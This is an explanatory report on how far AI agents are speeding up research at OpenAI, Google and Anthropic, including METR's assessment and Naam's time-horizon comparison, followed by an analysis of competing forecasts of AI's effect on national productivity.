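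In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the November figures, agents working alone failed at about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which suggests that the system needs a lot of direction.

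### Heavier use and what researchers think of it

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In mid-August their agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's daily use, valued at OpenAI's customer prices, rose from just over $600 to $2,400 over the same two months, though some of that increase may reflect more expensive models.

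None of this measures research progress, since an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. The number of experiments is a slightly better measure. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But it had also acquired much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments with or without agents.

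Agents do seem to have taken over some troubleshooting. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. (Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI's post mentions only one.)

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, a productivity gain of about two thirds. But the question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

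In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

### Google's finding and Naam's factor of 133

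The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research and development. Agents were automating parts of the work, but people were still involved.

The writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. Forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon and expect AI to soon do tasks that take people years. Naam calculated that the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September 2026. The equivalent for researchers' real tasks was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, shorter by factors of about 133 and 177.

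The figures for OpenAI and Google come from agents' results on real work, although the human completion times used to calculate them are estimates. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the horizon that METR's tests would be expected to give. Nobody has observed a model succeeding at 80% of tasks that long, and in May METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

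The success rates for October give a rough check on the 12 minutes. Suppose that a typical task in the two groups takes about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and that METR's logistic curve fits OpenAI's tasks. The log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), are then −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a fall of 0.46 when the time doubles. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, so the number of halvings needed to get from 2 hours 50 minutes to the 80% horizon is

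(1.39 + 0.16) / 0.46 ≈ 3.4

That gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure, but the calculation extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, so someone who hears only "12 minutes" will underestimate what the agents can do.

The factor of 133 also comes from a comparison between different models. When Naam matches the projections to the models in each company's data, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Using the best available model on only one side of the comparison therefore accounts for about a factor of four in the headline ratio. The forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario are less accurate than the matched projections, with ratios of 111 and 114.

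### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for the projection. This is a fair criticism of the 26.7-hour figure, but the conversion would have to overstate horizons by a factor of 33 to explain the whole matched gap at OpenAI. Errors in METR's human times seem far too small to explain it, since the largest error ErnestScribbler considered changed horizons by a factor of 2.3.

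Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case their data would be weak evidence about the best AI. Anthropic has published some evidence of rapid change. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is easier than finishing it unaided, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if Anthropic is ahead, that wouldn't explain the matched ratios, which compare models with their own projected horizons.

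The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an idea work that can't work. METR's tests contain few such tasks, because people have completed most of them. Even a small share of impossible tasks can sharply reduce an 80% horizon. The example agent from the discussion of METR's method succeeds at 94% of 8-minute tasks and 80% of 32-minute ones. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, it would succeed at only 80% of the 8-minute tasks (0.85 × 0.94), so its 80% horizon would fall from 32 minutes to 8. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

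The human times may also not be comparable, because METR times people who have never seen the project, while an estimate for a task at OpenAI may assume a researcher who knows the code. If newcomers need four times as long, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would count as a 48-minute task in METR's tests. Together with the effect of impossible tasks in the example, this would reduce the matched ratio from 33 to about 2. Nobody has measured either effect at OpenAI, so the true gap could be much larger. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard on tasks from Epoch's own staff, which suggests that messiness explains at least part of the gap.

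Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is harder to establish, because researchers delegate more difficult work as models improve. Suppose researchers first delegate only routine tasks, and agents succeed at 40% of them. Later, the researchers delegate equal numbers of routine and difficult tasks, and agents succeed at 70% of the routine ones and 30% of the difficult ones. The reported success rate rises only from 40% to 50%, although the success rate on routine tasks has risen by 30 percentage points.

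OpenAI says its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. That output must include a great deal of work that nobody would have given to an agent before. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove the effect of this change in tasks, because some three-hour tasks are much harder for AI than others. The change makes agents' progress look slower than it is, while the growth of monitoring would make it look faster, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

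### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR instead asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work.

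METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this conclusion was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
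| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

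*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, for example, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. The 80% estimate is a judgement and could be well off, because there was no version of Anthropic working without AI for comparison. METR also thinks that other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

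The estimate depends heavily on benchmark scores. Someone who doubts that an index of test scores tracks useful ability has the same reason to doubt that doubling the index's growth means doubling real progress. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's finding about well-specified tasks. However, AI companies produce models that do better at well-specified tasks as part of their work, so the scores are closer to finished output here than at a law firm.

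Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so even full publication might not have resolved the question. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

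That doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

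According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

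### How agents can fail often and still speed up research

Low unaided success and faster research are compatible because a failed attempt can cost a researcher very little. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. The researcher does something else while the agent works, and does the task by hand if the attempt fails. With a success rate of 46%, the researcher spends an average of

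20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes

That makes the researcher about 1.5 times as fast. Agents would save time on such tasks if they succeeded more than 11% of the time. The success rate needed on GDPval was higher, about 28%, because reviewing the AI's work took experts more than a quarter as long as doing the task themselves. Many research tasks are quicker to check, such as fixing a crashed training run, which either starts again or doesn't.

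Researchers can do even better by choosing what to delegate. With the same times, a 79% success rate makes them about 3.1 times as fast, compared with 1.2 times at a 25% rate. They can also rescue a failing attempt with a short instruction instead of starting again. An 80% horizon is a useful guide to when a company can stop supervising its agents, but agents can be worth using long before then.

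But these savings alone would probably not double the pace of research. If 70% of a researcher's work became 1.5 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole job would be about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the low end of what METR considers plausible. A doubling would require more, such as agents running useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for, or much higher success rates at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

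Work other than coding can also be a bottleneck in AI research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the amount of code can therefore increase much more than the pace of research, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The evidence for acceleration also comes mainly from one company. Google's agents had a similar 80% horizon to OpenAI's, but Google found no significant acceleration overall. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it expects the overall pace to rise less than its figures for code and experiments have. A company whose agents often fail can therefore progress quickly or slowly, depending on what limits its research.

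Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, with each generation of models continuing to speed up work on the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main constraint, and that computing power may also matter more. In its August data, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced, so decisions about which research to pursue still depended on people.

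## National productivity: one formula, two forecasts

AI companies employ a tiny share of all workers, so faster research inside them hardly affects national productivity until ordinary firms produce more too. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel forecast nearly 7%. Both forecasts used the same formula, and the tenfold difference comes from the values chosen for its four inputs.

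### What the formula multiplies

A country's output per hour can rise because workers get more equipment, or because people find better ways to use the workers and equipment they already have. Total factor productivity (TFP) covers only the second. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate what is left over:

TFP growth = output growth − s × labour growth − (1 − s) × capital growth

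Here s is labour's share of national income. Suppose s is 0.6, output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and capital by 3%. Labour then accounts for 0.6 points of the growth and capital for 1.2, which leaves 1.2 points for TFP. Output per hour, or labour productivity, grows by 2%. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it includes any error in measuring the other quantities.

Acemoglu forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) using Hulten's theorem, which he explains in an article for Project Syndicate. The TFP gain is the share of tasks that AI automates multiplied by the average cost saving. If AI halved the cost of a fifth of the economy's tasks, TFP would rise by 10%.

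Both forecasts calculate each factor by multiplying two numbers. The affected share is the share of GDP from tasks that AI could help with, times the proportion of those tasks where AI is worth paying for. The cost saving is the saving in labour costs times labour's share of the value produced. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
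| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth paying for | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 0.68 points a year.

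### Where the two forecasts part

The first input, the exposed share, matters most. If it were 20% instead of 60%, Aghion and Bunel's ten-year gain would fall from 6.8% to 2.3%. The 20% comes from a study of which tasks language models could make much faster, and the 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but assume the two shares are similar.

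Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on the second input. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs AI was worth adopting for only 23% of the tasks it could do. Using that figure in a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel allowed for computing costs to fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. Cheaper computing doesn't remove every cost, though. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), separates the cost of running a model from the cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which is often high and hard to observe.

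For the third input, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one on customer support and one on professional writing. Aghion and Bunel used a later, higher figure for customer support and added an experiment in which AI sped up programmers by 56%. Acemoglu had rejected that experiment because its task was too narrow. The studies of software firms support his caution, since large gains in code led to much smaller gains in finished software. But all three experiments used tools that are now several generations old.

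Aghion and Bunel also report a range. The lowest plausible inputs give 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu's forecast, and the highest give 1.24. Later estimates also vary widely. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) built up an estimate from 65 American industries and got as much as 0.9 points.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, offers three scenarios instead of a forecast. Their inputs roughly fit the same formula. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the scenarios' results for GDP and unemployment.

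| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks AI does | TFP gain over six years | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | +1.6% | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | 3.1% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 13.4% | +32% | Nearly 12% |

The formula leaves out AI's effect on research. A one-off cost saving raises the level of productivity and then stops adding to growth, while faster discovery could raise growth permanently. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this omission the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, because he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could affect it. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research and say their estimate may therefore be too low. They add that it may be too high if a few large companies keep control of data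 and computing power and shut out new competitors.

### GATE and the last tasks to automate

People who expect very fast growth use a different kind of model. Epoch AI released one, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in March 2025. In GATE, investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Once AI can do a task, the economy can add "digital workers" to it by running more copies. GATE holds TFP constant, so its growth comes from adding these workers, along with chips and other capital.

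GATE combines all the tasks in the economy into a single quantity of work, T:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI do, and ρ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. GATE allows only negative values of ρ, so the tasks that AI can't do become a bottleneck. The default is −0.65. In the model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to software development, ρ was −3, which makes the bottleneck much tighter.

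Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks in unlimited amounts. If all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the formula implies that total work can grow by at most a factor of (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ). If nobody can switch tasks, the limit is (1 − f)^(1/ρ).

| Share of tasks AI can do | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers can't move | ρ = −3, workers move | ρ = −3, workers can't move |
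| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times | 22 times | 2.2 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

With tight bottlenecks and workers who can't move to other tasks, automating 90% of tasks only about doubles the work an economy can do, while automating the last 10% removes the limit. So the most important assumption is about whether AI will eventually do practically everything. Epoch AI assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation, and that software can replace people in every task, although physical work would need robots.

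In GATE, growth takes off before automation is complete. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report growth of more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Aghion and Bunel also assume that AI affects 30% of tasks (60% × 50%), but they get less than 1% a year. In their calculation, AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 40%, whereas in GATE, AI takes over the tasks and does far more of them, and the workers move to other work.

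Potlogea and Ho don't take GATE's numbers literally. By default, the model predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. When they added cautious investors, underinvestment in research and workers who can't change tasks, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation. GATE also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho see this partly as a sign that the world invests too little, but it is at least as good a reason to suspect that the model leaves out something investors know about. They conclude that confidence in either direction is unjustified, which seems fair because the model's results depend so much on tasks nobody has yet automated.

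RAND simulated the difference between AI that only assists people and AI that can replace them completely. Annual GDP growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average with full replacement, and 2.6 points higher at the median. The gap is large but far below GATE's figures.

Jones and Tonetti explain why the gains from replacing workers with machines can build up slowly. A firm that switches a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than a worker gains nothing at first, but it gains in later years because machines improve faster than people do. They found that machines in American industries have historically improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

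Experts disagree mainly about this step. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. Among the experts, views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement than views about how fast AI would improve. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and American GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% typically found in official and private medium-run forecasts.

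### Line shafts and the productivity J-curve

Even if AI eventually brings large gains, they may take years to appear in the statistics. The usual precedent is factory electrification. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it brought large gains only once firms had rebuilt their factories. Aghion and Bunel explain that in the old layout, a single engine turned a long line shaft that drove all the machines, so similar machines had to stand side by side along it. In the 1910s, wiring and small motors gave each machine its own power, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Aghion and Bunel put the delay at about thirty years.

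Aghion and Bunel also use the precedent to estimate the size of the gain. Electricity raised Europe's productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and information technology raised America's by 0.8 points from the late 1990s. Both boosts faded once adoption was complete. The comparison is a much weaker guide to timing. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains should come within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put the gains in the early 2050s.

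The productivity J-curve explains why measured productivity might fall before it rises. Suppose a firm's 100 employees each produce one unit of output, and the firm assigns five of them to work out how to use AI. Output drops to 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The five are producing valuable things, such as new procedures and training, but national statistics mostly don't count these as output. Later, the five return to production, and the 100 employees together make 110 units. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like the letter J.

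Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, told Feng that some American firms are on the downward part of the J-curve, where staff are exploring AI but not yet producing more. He said most firms barely use it, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. If he is right, national productivity should rise as more firms join that last group. But a disappointing productivity figure alone is not evidence for the J-curve, because a useless technology would also cost money and produce no gain.

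### How much firms use AI

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data in which about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms used AI. Part of the difference probably comes from which firms each survey reached, since larger firms are more likely to use AI.

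The surveys agree more closely on how intensively people use AI. The executives in Yotzov's survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers in many occupations use generative AI, but that in most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half do. This leaves room for growth even without better models, because many non-users have colleagues who use AI for nearly identical work.

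Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5 points a year. That figure covers whole firms and doesn't measure TFP, but it is much closer to Aghion and Bunel's forecast than to Acemoglu's.

Executives can misjudge their own firms, just as the developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed. Another survey of American executives, reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. The gains also seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from cutting costs, which fits poorly with a formula based on cost savings.

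### Productivity growth since 2019

Furman calculates that American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. Growth at that rate comes to about 14% by the middle of 2026. He attributes about half a percentage point of the total to AI, which would be around one-thirtieth of the growth. He expects annual growth to rise eventually from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

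*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the recent rise in productivity growth seems mostly to have begun before generative AI spread. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting effects are likely. They published the paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so it has little on the agents released since June.

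Imas reads the data more optimistically. In March 2026 he wrote that a large upward revision to the national figures showed signs of gains from AI. But the economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that higher TFP did not explain the growth of 2024 and 2025, and that TFP had since been falling. They can disagree this much partly because TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it changes whenever statisticians revise the other figures.

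The strongest case for an early effect comes from a single industry, the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing (including data centres).

| Growth in output per worker | Information sector | Whole economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |
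| Yearly average, 2010 to 2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |

The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the bank's figures imply that each produced about four times as much as the average worker in early 2024, which makes the sector about 7% of the economy. It grew six points faster than usual, which would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth, a substantial part of the one-point rise in the national figure.

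It doesn't follow that AI made the sector's workers more productive. A data centre produces a lot of computing with very few staff, so selling more computing to AI companies raises output per worker even if nobody in the sector uses AI. One year is also a short period for a small and fast-changing industry. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found that productivity trends in each group had been fairly steady. If AI use were already having a broad effect, productivity should be growing faster in the high-exposure group, which includes finance and business services as well as information.

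### Data centres and GDP

Building data centres raises GDP immediately, whether or not anyone uses AI productively, because GDP includes investment. Imports reduce the effect. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported equipment, GDP rises by $40 million. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports of computers and parts offset much of that contribution in some quarters.

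This spending can also raise labour productivity by increasing the equipment per worker, but it should not raise TFP, which excludes growth due to extra capital. The distinction matters for forecasts because GDP growth would fall if investors lost confidence and stopped building, even while AI use was making firms more productive. If they kept building but firms found no good use for the computing, GDP would rise for a while without any gain from AI use. Carollo and colleagues also find that the building boom has pushed up prices for memory chips and some other goods enough to raise overall inflation.

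GDP may understate AI production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an August 2026 estimate that American growth figures are about 0.3 percentage points too low because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. Correcting this would make the AI industry look larger, but would not show whether an insurer or a law firm gets more done with AI.

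### What national data can detect, and how soon

Small changes in productivity growth are hard to detect because growth varies from year to year for other reasons. Suppose it varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and economists know what the average would be without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 95% confidence level, they would need about (2.8 / extra growth)² years of data, with extra growth measured in percentage points per year.

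| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Years of data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 1,600 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 17 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, highest estimate | 0.9 | 10 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2.1 | 2 |
| GATE, with 30% of tasks automated | 17 or more | Less than 1 |

National data can therefore rule out explosive growth quickly, and they showed no sign of it by mid-2026. But they can't settle whether Acemoglu's forecast or Aghion and Bunel's is closer within the ten years both cover. Even a clear rise in productivity growth wouldn't show that AI caused it. Since 2019, productivity growth has been about 0.6 percentage points above Furman's 1.5% baseline. That is close to the gain Aghion and Bunel predict from AI, but growth picked up too early for AI to explain most of the increase.

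This calculation ignores other problems with real statistics. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI lets a law firm review contracts for half the price and the official price index misses the change, the firm's output appears to halve even though it reviews just as many contracts. Some gains from AI also appear in the wrong place, because when a bank uses AI to improve its services, the improvement counts as banking output.

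Comparisons between industries should reveal any effect sooner than national totals, which dilute an effect on a few exposed industries. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure, productivity gains that accompany AI investment, and lasting changes in employment among exposed workers. They point to early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than laying off staff. A productivity gap that kept growing for several years in finance, law and consulting would be especially informative, because building data centres could not easily explain it.
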